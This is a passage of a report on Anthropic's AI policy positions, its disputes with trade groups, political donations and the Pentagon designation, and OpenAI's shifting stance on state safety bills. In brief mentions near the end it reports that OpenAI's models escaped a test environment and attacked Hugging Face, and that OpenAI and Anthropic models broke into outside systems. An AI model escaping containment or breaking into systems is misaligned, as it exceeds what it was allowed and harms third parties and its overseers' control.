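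Lansing suspects that Anthropic benefits instead by winning public trust. On this view, loud support for safety makes the company look trustworthy to a suspicious public, and supporting a mild law lets it prove its good intentions with little sacrifice. Lansing contrasts Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 with its supposed opposition to the stronger SB 1047, which is misleading because Anthropic gave the final version of SB 1047 qualified approval. The broader argument is still plausible, and unlike Reason's, it does not require anyone else's costs to rise.

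Anthropic has also received few of the favours from Washington that a company would expect after capturing its regulator. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the company warned investors its political positions could lead to investigations, selective enforcement and worse treatment in government contracts. Anthropic was already in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk. Capture is easier to imagine in the states, where legislators have accepted some of Anthropic's amendments, but they have also accepted some from the trade associations.

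### The antitrust waiver

In 2026 Amodei also called for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let competing AI developers coordinate on safety without being accused of illegal collusion. According to PYMNTS, lawmakers, regulators and some smaller technology companies questioned whether the waiver would strengthen the largest developers, an objection the thresholds do not address.

Their concern is about coordination between competitors and does not depend on compliance costs. Antitrust law exists partly to stop competitors from agreeing to limit what they sell. If leading developers could jointly decide to delay new models, each could keep selling its current ones with less fear that a rival would release a better one. They might also write safety standards around their own methods, which smaller companies would then have to copy.

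The case for an antitrust waiver is that no company wants to slow down alone. thezvi concluded from the S-1 that Anthropic would accept embedded outside evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow development only if the whole industry did. An agreement between companies could solve that problem, but antitrust law may prevent one.

How much the waiver would add to developers' market power depends on how narrow it is. Permission to share information about cyberattacks or dangerous behaviour in models would add little, while permission to agree on release dates could add a lot. Where Amodei would set the limit is unconfirmed. OpenAI is also interested in the subject, and lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection when companies share information, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026).

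### Leading the Future

The argument over AI laws moved into election campaigns through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. The largest network of AI super PACs, Leading the Future, started in August 2025. It supports light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its founders modeled it on a cryptocurrency industry super PAC that had spent heavily against unfriendly candidates in 2024.

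Leading the Future said it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025 and had $70 million left at the end of the year, according to HR News' *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Its main committee told the Federal Election Commission that it had raised only $50.3 million. Some of the difference may have gone to affiliated groups, including a nonprofit that can run ads on political issues without naming its donors.

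*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future. *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (NDTV Profit) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave the same amount but withdrew a second $25 million gift after OpenAI employees protested. Leading the Future had just over $20 million left after the November elections.

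The network was created a month before Anthropic endorsed SB 53, so the endorsement cannot have caused its creation. The defeat of the federal moratorium in July 2025 is a more likely cause, since it left the states free to legislate, but Anthropic was only one of the moratorium's many opponents.

### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Public First, a rival network that wants stricter rules, began a few months after Leading the Future. The nonprofit at its centre, Public First Action, has ties to two super PACs, one for each party, according to Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight*.

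Anthropic gave the nonprofit Public First Action $20 million on 12 February 2026. Explaining the gift, Anthropic (2026) wrote that "vast resources" had gone to groups opposed to AI safeguards and that few organisations were working on the other side. It listed policies it shared with the group, including transparency, chip export controls and opposition to preemption unless Congress passed stronger safeguards. It also denied that it was trying to hold back smaller developers.

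Anthropic gave Public First Action another $20 million on 21 July. It said that both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that the group could not use them to influence any candidate's election. The company had not mentioned this limit in its February announcement.

The restriction is weaker than it sounds, because if Anthropic pays for a group's educational work, the group can save its other donations for elections. Earle reported that Public First Action gave $3 million to a committee supporting Alex Bores, the sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. If the group respected Anthropic's terms, that money came from other donors, but Anthropic's gifts may have made it easier to spare. Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei personally gave $1 million to the network.

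### The elections

The two networks fought hardest in primaries. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler wrote in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (2026) that both "largely retreated from their direct support for candidates in most general elections". Sledge found that only 5% of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general election races by late October. The table shows four races with large sums on at least one side.

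| Race | Leading the Future and linked groups | Groups favouring stricter rules | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary, June | More than $8.1 million against Alex Bores | Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| Montana's 1st District, November | $590,428 for Aaron Flint, a Republican | Guardrails Alliance: more than $1 million against Flint | Flint lost |
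| South Carolina, Senate, November | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, a Republican | No spending known | Graham lost |
| Scott Wiener's House race in California, November | No spending known | Public First: $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener | Wiener won |

The New York figures come from Stan. Sledge's total for both sides is a little lower, at $21.3 million. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports the Wiener payment.

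Leading the Future prevailed in the New York primary, its most expensive fight with Public First, but the result did not clearly settle the argument over AI safety in its favour, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on the issue. NDTV Profit reported that the network's role in defeating Bores then mobilised safety advocates against it.

Montana is the only November race in which AI groups are known to have spent on opposite sides. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* describes one of those groups, Guardrails Alliance, as critical of AI. Guardrails Alliance is separate from Public First, the network Anthropic helped fund, so even this race was not a contest between that network and Leading the Future.

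Leading the Future backed 48 candidates for Congress in all, of whom 41 won, with two contests undecided when NDTV Profit published its report. Public First backed 17, of whom ten won. Leading the Future's better record is weak evidence of its influence because it mostly chose safe seats. Public First's notable successes included Wiener and Manny Rutinel, an architect of Colorado's AI law, but several of the Republicans it supported lost.

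These results are hard to credit to the money. Democrats did well almost everywhere, and two-thirds of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI would do society more harm than good. Some of the winning candidates Leading the Future backed may not help it. Byron Donalds, whom it supported with more than $2 million in Florida's race for governor, came out in favour of state AI regulation.

The amounts are also uncertain. NDTV Profit puts Public First's total at more than $63 million, by the group's own count, and Leading the Future's at least $54 million. Together these exceed $117 million, but Stan cites a tracker's count of only $79 million in spending by all AI super PACs on House and Senate races. The larger sum probably includes state races or general advertising. If Public First's total includes educational work, it may also include some of Anthropic's $40 million.

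### Which spending came from the breaks

Anthropic's lobbying mostly resembles that of other large technology companies. It spent $3.1 million on federal lobbying in 2025 and more than $3.5 million in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). In the second quarter it spent nearly $2 million, more than OpenAI's $1.2 million but less than Microsoft's $2.69 million, Google's $3.57 million and Meta's $5.99 million. Its lobbyists worked on safety standards and export controls, but also on defence procurement, cybersecurity and AI in health care.

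The increase has several ordinary explanations. Anthropic's revenue grew about thirteenfold in a year, and in June 2026 the government's export controls forced it to take models offline. OpenAI, whose politics are different, nearly doubled its lobbying in the first half of the year, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Lobbyists and policy experts attributed the industry's higher spending to more political fights and an effort to build a more permanent presence in Washington.

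Anthropic also has an employee-funded political action committee, AnthroPAC, which it registered on 3 April 2026 to give money to candidates from both parties. Employees contribute voluntarily, up to $5,000 each a year, and many large corporations have similar committees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

Anthropic's $40 million for Public First Action is about seven times what it spent on federal lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, and a company of its size would not normally need to fund a campaign for stricter regulation of itself. The gifts promoted the same policies that had set Anthropic against the trade associations. Its opinions on AI policy probably led to both the gifts and the breaks, rather than the breaks causing the gifts. In February, Anthropic gave the money on the other side as its reason,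 not a dispute with an association.

The cost was also small for Anthropic, a little over 0.1% of its revenue in those nine months. The company told investors it expected to keep supporting political groups and speaking about AI policy.

Leaving ITI could raise Anthropic's lobbying costs more directly, because the company must now do some of the association's work itself. Anthropic spent $2.11 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, including on the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). That was only slightly more than in the second quarter, but news of the resignation came three weeks before the third quarter ended, so any lasting effect would appear only in later filings.

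## Effects on government contracts, customers and trade-group support

Anthropic warned in its October 2026 prospectus that its "public positions on AI regulation and safety" could expose it to political backlash, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. By then the US government had barred the company from military work in a dispute over what the armed forces could do with Claude. It is much less clear whether Anthropic's positions on AI bills made that dispute worse.

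### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon and was the first frontier developer to put its models on classified government networks. It prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that Anthropic allow "all lawful use", and the company refused, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). Dario Amodei said the company "cannot in good conscience accede" to the demand, as quoted in Lee's *Is it Easy or Tricky to Defend Big Tech* (2026).

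On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that they intended to remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found that Claude was a "significant supply chain risk", a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. The Pentagon's chief information officer then ordered the removal of all Anthropic products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

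By September the Defense Department was about to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that the department did not use Claude for "war activities" or in its supply chain, which does not rule out other uses. His remarks appear in *Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026), a post on a partisan website.

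The direct loss is small for Anthropic. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, and the entire $200 million contract equals about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026.

The indirect loss could be much larger, because contractors had to stop using Claude in defence work, and some may have found it simpler to stop using it altogether. Anthropic says the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in missed business and damaged its reputation, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* (2026). Anthropic has a reason to make the harm look large, because it is suing over the exclusion.

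### The court rulings

The administration had designated Anthropic under two statutes, so the company filed two lawsuits. It won one and lost the other.

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The statute in the case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and she found that enforcing contract terms in good faith did not qualify. She also found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

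The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. The majority held that Anthropic manipulated Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's motive did not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a critical defence system using Claude might "fail to engage".

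The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, holding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term rather than for its advocacy on AI policy, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had written the law to stop threats such as foreign sabotage, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

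The California injunction still stands but gives defence contractors little relief because the FASCSA designation remains in force (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably grant it, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. It is unconfirmed whether the court has ruled on the request.

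### Whether the legislative breaks contributed

The limits on military use are the best-supported explanation for the designation. Anthropic kept its Pentagon contract after it opposed the federal moratorium and endorsed SB 53, and lost it as soon as the talks on military use failed. Michael gave the same reason on CNBC, saying Anthropic's terms of service did not let the Pentagon do what it needed. If Anthropic had accepted "all lawful use", the Pentagon would almost certainly not have designated it.

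This does not explain why the Pentagon went so far. It could have ended the contract and bought from someone else without stopping its contractors from using Claude. Hegseth found that no "less intrusive measures" were reasonably available, but he and Trump had announced the outcome four days earlier. In a brief supporting a rehearing, 17 former national security officials called the designation politically motivated and wrote that the decision came first, "with rationales supplied after the fact", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The dates support their complaint about the procedure but do not identify the political motive.

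OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts prohibit using its technology for mass domestic surveillance or to direct autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the Pentagon accepts those limits from OpenAI, that also suggests something besides the limits counted against Anthropic.

Anthropic's record on legislation need not be why the Pentagon treated it differently from OpenAI. Two contracts can prohibit the same use but differ on who decides whether a mission breaks the rule. OpenAI has also described its role as helping to inform decisions about military AI, "not make them alone", which is more deferential than Anthropic's position. The Pentagon had also argued with Anthropic over whether its contract allowed an overseas operation, and the appeals court cited that argument as a reason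 to doubt the company's reliability.

Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium had reportedly annoyed White House staff, David Sacks had accused the company of regulatory capture, and its first donation to Public First Action came 15 days before Trump and Hegseth's announcement. It is plausible that the administration was more willing to punish Anthropic than it would have been to punish another supplier. But the dispute began at the Pentagon, and the known complaints about Anthropic's politics came from the White House.

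Lin's finding of retaliation is the closest to direct evidence, but it may have little to do with AI bills. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the protected speech as statements about "public policy related to the use of AI". Anthropic's public objections to autonomous weapons and surveillance fit that description at least as well as its support for SB 53 does. The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite conclusion about the government's motive, although it was reviewing a different designation.

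A think tank aligned with Trump has since cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier models in a brief urging the D.C. Circuit not to rehear the case, according to Foretek (2026), in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*. Because the brief dates from November, it is evidence of how Anthropic's critics argue but not of why Hegseth acted in March.

The evidence that Anthropic's breaks with trade groups over legislation contributed to the designation is circumstantial and fairly weak. The breaks may have made the punishment harsher, but they probably did not start the dispute. It is unconfirmed whether any official has linked the designation to Anthropic's position on a particular bill.

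The prospectus adds little to this evidence because it lists so many risks. According to InfoCom, it even includes possible visa decisions against Anthropic's employees. Its risk section is almost 70,000 words long, more than four times the length of Meta's and the longest in any of the technology filings that Axios compared in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026).

### The associations' letter and briefs

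The associations that had lobbied against Anthropic's positions on AI bills quickly defended the company. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth's formal finding, CCIA (2026) announced that it had written to the White House with TechNet, SIIA and the Business Software Alliance (BSA). The groups thanked the administration for promoting American leadership in AI, but warned that designating an American company "will inevitably lead to unintended consequences". In a blunter statement, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, objected to treating procurement law "as a sanction mechanism".

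TechNet, CCIA, ITI and SIIA then filed a joint court brief supporting Anthropic, which TechNet (2026) announced on 16 March. The groups argued that agencies could not bypass the law "at presidential or secretarial command", as Lee quoted them. MLex's *Trade associations support Anthropic's challenge to US risk designation* (2026) reports that SIIA, CCIA and other associations filed a brief in April that also accused the government of violating the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic. This was a bolder claim because these groups depend on good relations with the administration.

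TechNet, CCIA and SIIA had all asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 and had welcomed or supported the federal moratorium, but these disagreements with Anthropic evidently did not stop them from helping it.

NetChoice and CTA, two other associations, had made no statement about the dispute by the end of May, according to Lee. Both had praised Trump's AI framework in March.

CTA's earlier conduct makes it less likely that this silence was a penalty for Anthropic's positions. In August 2025, CTA joined TechNet, CCIA and two other groups in a brief supporting Anthropic in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a copyright case about AI training. The trial judge had let the case proceed as a class action, which combines many people's claims. The associations argued that the order deprived AI companies of the chance to defend themselves, according to TechNet. CCIA (2025) put Anthropic's possible liability at up to $1 trillion.

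The brief came about five weeks after the Senate removed the moratorium, which CTA had supported and Anthropic had opposed, so that disagreement did not stop CTA from helping Anthropic. The difference in 2026 was probably that defending Anthropic meant criticising a president whose AI policy CTA was praising. But Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 in the meantime, and resentment over that bill may also have played a part. NetChoice did not sign the *Bartz* brief, so its silence in 2026 was not a clear change.

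### Why the briefs say little about goodwill

The associations had good reasons to file these briefs whatever they thought of Anthropic. Many of their members sell to the federal government. If the Pentagon can designate a supplier for refusing a contract term, it can threaten any of those members with the same treatment in a negotiation. In her dissent, Henderson described this choice between accepting a term and risking designation. After the ruling, CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) criticised the decision for creating uncertainty for contractors.

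Some trade-group members also have a lot of money at stake in Anthropic. Amazon and Nvidia are investors. Anthropic has committed to buy about $110 billion of computing capacity from Amazon and an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion from Google, according to CNA. Amazon and Google, which have both belonged to CCIA and TechNet, would be hurt if a government ban left Anthropic unable to pay them.

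The *Bartz* brief also served a common interest, because other AI developers train models on copyrighted material and would be exposed to similar claims if class actions became easier to bring. CCIA's statement on the case was about the growth of the whole AI industry.

The briefs show that the associations were not angry enough with Anthropic to ignore their own interests to punish it. No association is known to have done a favour that helped only Anthropic, or to have softened its letter on a bill because Anthropic asked, either of which would be a better test of goodwill.

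ITI's support in March also doesn't show its current attitude toward Anthropic, because the company resigned six months later. It is unconfirmed whether ITI has supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. An association can also withdraw goodwill in ways outsiders don't see, such as leaving a company out of early discussions or giving the company's staff less help.

### Revenue since 2024

Anthropic's sales have grown very fast during its disputes with the associations. The table draws on Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026) and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026), which both report on the company's updated prospectus. The 2024 figure is calculated from the 2025 growth rate.

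| Period | Revenue | Breaks in the same period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $0.39 billion | SB 1047 | Mint |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | Federal moratorium, SB 53 | Mint |
| January to June 2026 | $16.29 billion | Illinois SB 315 | Mint |
| July to September 2026 | $16.96 billion | Chip bills and resignation from ITI | Financial Express |

By the end of September 2026, Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers that had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from just over 950 a year earlier. Businesses evidently did not abandon Anthropic in large numbers because of its politics or because the Pentagon called it a security risk.

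But the figures can't rule out that the breaks cost Anthropic sales, because nobody knows how fast it would have grown without them. Much of the growth came from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work, and demand that strong could hide a substantial loss. If Anthropic lost 3% of its sales for political reasons, that would be about $500 million in the third quarter, close to its operating loss of $567 million, but it would be hard to notice when revenue rose 47% from the previous quarter.

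The breaks were also spread over more than two years, so no single date divides the revenue figures into before and after. Some customers may have chosen Anthropic because they trusted a company that asked for stricter rules. In that case, the revenue figures combine any business lost because of the breaks with the business gained.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026 and that the company returned to an operating loss after its first operating profit. Anthropic resigned from ITI that quarter, but there is no evidence of a connection. Revenue had more than doubled in the second quarter, a pace few companies could sustain. Williams (2026), in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong*, called the reason for the slowdown the biggest open question about the company's finances.

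### What investors paid

Investors were not deterred either. Anthropic's value rose in the first half of 2026, which included the Pentagon's designation. The company's net loss of about $80 billion for those six months came mostly from accounting charges linked to that rise.

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after the company sold them at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company had raised in a stock market listing, according to Adevărul. The shares closed that day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. Adevărul puts Anthropic's value at about $1.5 trillion at the offer price but $1.27 trillion at the higher closing price, so the two figures probably count different numbers of shares.

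The price then fell to about $87 before trading opened the next morning. Michael repeated on CNBC that day that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, and the podcast host Steve Bannon complained that the administration had chosen a bad moment. The interview cannot have caused most of the fall, because the shares had already dropped from an opening price of $111.50 the day before.

A high valuation also doesn't show how much the breaks cost Anthropic. Investors pay for the profits they expect, and they may have wanted to own the company badly enough to accept some political risk for a slightly lower price. Anthropic described that risk in its prospectus, so the share price may already include such a discount, but nobody can separate it from the other factors that affect the price.

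### Objections from customers, investors and partners

No customer, investor or partner is confirmed to have objected to Anthropic's breaks with the associations. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that people in the industry had criticized its positions and its executives' statements, but InfoCom's account doesn't name them.

Of Anthropic's investors, Nvidia has the clearest reason to object, because the chip bills that Anthropic supported would restrict Nvidia's sales. It could lobby against the bills through ITI without criticising Anthropic directly. Because Nvidia sells chips to the AI industry, a public quarrel with a leading developer would also hurt its business.

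Customers have suffered more visibly from the government's actions against Anthropic. A business that lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 during the June 2026 export restrictions had a practical reason to find a second supplier, whatever its views on AI legislation. Anthropic told investors that similar measures could recur and damage its reputation with customers and partners, according to Mint. It is unconfirmed whether Anthropic's legislative positions had anything to do with the restrictions.

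Shareholders who dislike those positions can sell their shares, but they have little power to make Anthropic rejoin an association or withdraw its support for a bill. The founders control 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders, and a trust whose members have no financial interest in the company elects most of the board, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

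## How OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers responded

In 2024 OpenAI, Google and Meta wrote letters criticising SB 1047. Two years later OpenAI was supporting state safety laws and asking Congress for mandatory national rules. Google and Meta had changed much less, as far as their public statements show. OpenAI's new position resembles Anthropic's, but OpenAI had several reasons of its own to adopt it.

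### The letters on SB 1047

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei all signed a statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047*. They disagreed, however, about who should regulate that risk.

OpenAI sent Scott Wiener a letter opposing the bill on 21 August 2024, the same day that Amodei told Newsom its benefits probably outweighed its costs (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, supported the bill's focus on safety but thought the federal government should regulate frontier models. He argued that federal agencies knew more about chemical and biological weapons, and that states would compete with them for the few available experts. He also expected engineers and entrepreneurs to leave California.

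Kwon's main objection applied to any state law on frontier safety, so no amendment could have met it, and he did not ask for any. He thought states should deal with issues such as biased hiring software and deepfakes. He named three federal AI bills that OpenAI had endorsed, which he said would support the federal AI Safety Institute, widen access to research resources and teach people about AI. None of these aims involves new duties for developers, so OpenAI was asking California to wait for federal rules that Congress was not close to passing.

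Google told lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Google took this position even though its parent company, Alphabet, was already an investor in Anthropic, as Nidumolu noted for Reuters in *Anthropic says California AI bill's benefits likely outweigh costs*. Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers at length, and The Markup counted it among the bill's opponents.

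Meta's main concern was open models. In a June letter to Wiener, its deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, objected to "unrealistic obligations on open source providers" and to a mandate to meet standards that did not exist, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Users had downloaded its Llama model more than 300 million times, and Meta could not control what they did with it. It argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they feared liability for other people's uses. Anthropic does not give its Claude models away and can cut off a customer who misuses them, so part of the disagreement between the two companies came from how they distribute their models.

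Anthropic was more critical than these larger companies on one subject, the whistleblower protections. The Markup found that Google, Meta and Microsoft had said little about them in their letters, while Anthropic had asked the legislature to narrow them.

Like Anthropic in July, some smaller organisations criticised the bill without rejecting the idea of a state law. Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face (2024), which all work on open-source software or AI, wrote to Wiener on 8 August that they supported responsible development but saw "significant room" to improve the bill for open-source developers.

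Elon Musk, who founded the AI developer xAI, was the other prominent industry figure to give SB 1047 cautious support, according to Axios. He would probably have supported it without Anthropic's example, since in 2023 he had signed an open letter asking AI companies to pause training their most powerful systems for at least six months, a much more drastic step than anything in the bill.

### The moratorium and later federal proposals

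Google and Meta supported the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws in their own names, as shown by the Senate Commerce Committee's published list of supporters. The list does not include OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon, but it does include the trade groups TechNet and ITI, both of which have had OpenAI and Amazon as members. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI, Microsoft or Amazon made any public statement about the moratorium.

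Their absence from the list doesn't mean they opposed it. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations of Sen. Cruz's AI Framework* covers another deregulatory proposal by Ted Cruz, which included a bill to let AI companies seek waivers from federal rules. It includes Meta and Microsoft but not Google, although Google had supported Cruz's moratorium. Companies evidently consider more than whether they agree with a proposal when deciding whether to publicly endorse it.

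OpenAI's other statements from 2025 suggest that it sympathised with the moratorium's aims. In March, after interviewing Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, Axios (2025) wrote that leading AI companies had moved from "begging for regulation" to promoting policies that would help them grow and beat China. In August, after the moratorium had failed, Bloomberg Government reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were preparing a new campaign in the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI.

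### SB 53 before and after it became law

OpenAI asked Newsom for an alternative way to comply with state rules, but did not publicly ask him to reject SB 53. In a letter of 11 August 2025, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025) proposed that California treat a frontier developer as compliant if it had either signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI or made a safety agreement with a federal body such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for national security risks. The letter did not name SB 53, but that was the main frontier AI bill before the California legislature.

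The proposal would have suited OpenAI well. The company had just announced that it would sign the European code, and it already worked with CAISI, so it could have met the state's requirements without doing anything new. Lehane reasonably argued that federal experts can run tests involving classified information that a state can't. But a company's agreement with CAISI is voluntary, and testing a model for national security risks doesn't replace SB 53's public disclosures or whistleblower protections.

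When OpenAI (2025) published the letter, it warned that a patchwork of state rules could slow innovation without making AI safer. SB 53's final provision on equally strict federal laws partly resembles Lehane's idea but does not cover the European code. It is unconfirmed whether OpenAI's letter influenced the provision.

Large developers mostly left it to their trade associations to oppose SB 53 publicly. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists no frontier developer among the bill's opponents, whereas OpenAI, Google and Meta had all written in their own names against an earlier bill in 2024. They may have objected less to SB 53 because it was milder, or preferred not to oppose a popular bill openly. OpenAI, at least, had lobbied against SB 53 without opposing it publicly, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from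 California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

Meta called SB 53 a positive step after Newsom signed it. What Google said about the law before or after the signing is unconfirmed.

### OpenAI's change of position in 2026

In May 2026, OpenAI testified alongside Anthropic for the Illinois audit bill, SB 315. It told lawmakers that the bill would help create a national standard focused on the most capable models and leave smaller companies free to innovate, according to Shaw Local. Lehane told WIRED that OpenAI was trying to get similar laws passed in other states, as quoted in SoylentNews' *Here's why Anthropic and OpenAI are on board with Illinois safety testing*.

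On 3 June OpenAI (2026) published a policy agenda that supported SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the Illinois bill. OpenAI also asked Congress to set up a system of independent assessors and to require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models. It wanted a comprehensive federal law, once enacted, to preempt state laws on the same risks. This was close to Anthropic's position at the time.

OpenAI then asked for tougher rules than those in SB 53. On 21 August, it proposed that California require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and testing, and maintain stronger cybersecurity throughout development. A month earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face.

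OpenAI faced some of the same suspicion as Anthropic over the proposal. Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established developers by raising costs for newer ones. He also thought the protections might be necessary, and said that "both of those statements can exist at the same time." A year earlier, OpenAI had warned Newsom about the burden of regulation on small companies. In 2026 it sought to address this concern by limiting the main safety requirements to a few well-funded developers, much as Anthropic had proposed.

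On 9 September, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) urged Congress to pass mandatory national safety rules before it adjourned. Lehane wanted the rules to cover testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reports. He added that safety should take priority over more capable models if developers could not achieve both, and that shared standards should determine when to slow down or stop.

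OpenAI's demand for national rules was consistent with its stated support for federal regulation in 2024, but it now wanted binding duties for developers and encouraged states to act until Congress did. Lehane called this approach "reverse federalism", in which states would adopt similar rules that Congress could later turn into a national law. In his article, he did not repeat OpenAI's June request for preemption.

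Lehane also endorsed four California bills that the legislature had already passed. SB 813 and AB 1405 dealt with independent assessors and auditors, and the other two with children's use of chatbots and the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Lehane's article appeared, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

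Lehane wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53, but it did so only after the bill became law. He was more candid about the four new bills, acknowledging that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of them.

### Why OpenAI and Google opposed the Massachusetts evaluations

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed elsewhere but disagreed over a Massachusetts bill, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. The state Senate had voted to require an outside evaluation of each large developer's models at least every 120 days.

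OpenAI supported the proposal's independent audits, Lehane wrote, but objected to its evaluations of the models themselves. He said OpenAI preferred the federal government to require such evaluations because it could set consistent rules on assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. This fits OpenAI's preference since 2024 for federal control of anything close to national security.

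OpenAI had told Ryan that states should adopt the same standard as Illinois. But Illinois had departed from California and New York by requiring audits, and Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network complained that such changes undermined the common standard the industry wanted. OpenAI supported the Illinois law anyway, so its demand for uniformity left room for some variation among states, at least when the extra duty was a yearly compliance check rather than frequent access to its most capable models.

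Google's known objection to compulsory evaluations is narrower. It told Massachusetts negotiators that no standards for the tests existed yet. State or federal standards would weaken that objection, but whether Google would then support the requirement is unconfirmed.

Anthropic agreed that evaluators needed standards but was willing to start evaluations before a federal system existed. Waiting risked letting a weak federal law pass first and override state laws. OpenAI and Google apparently considered premature state evaluations the bigger risk. The year's security incidents do not explain the split, since models from both OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems.

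### Who spoke in their own name

In the table, "own" means that a company took the position itself. "Association" means that the company's own position is unconfirmed, but an association that has counted it as a member took a position. The company may not have agreed with it. On SB 315, for example, OpenAI supported the audits that TechNet criticised.

| Developer | SB 1047 | Federal moratorium | SB 53 | Illinois SB 315 | Massachusetts evaluations |
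|---|---|---|---|---|---|
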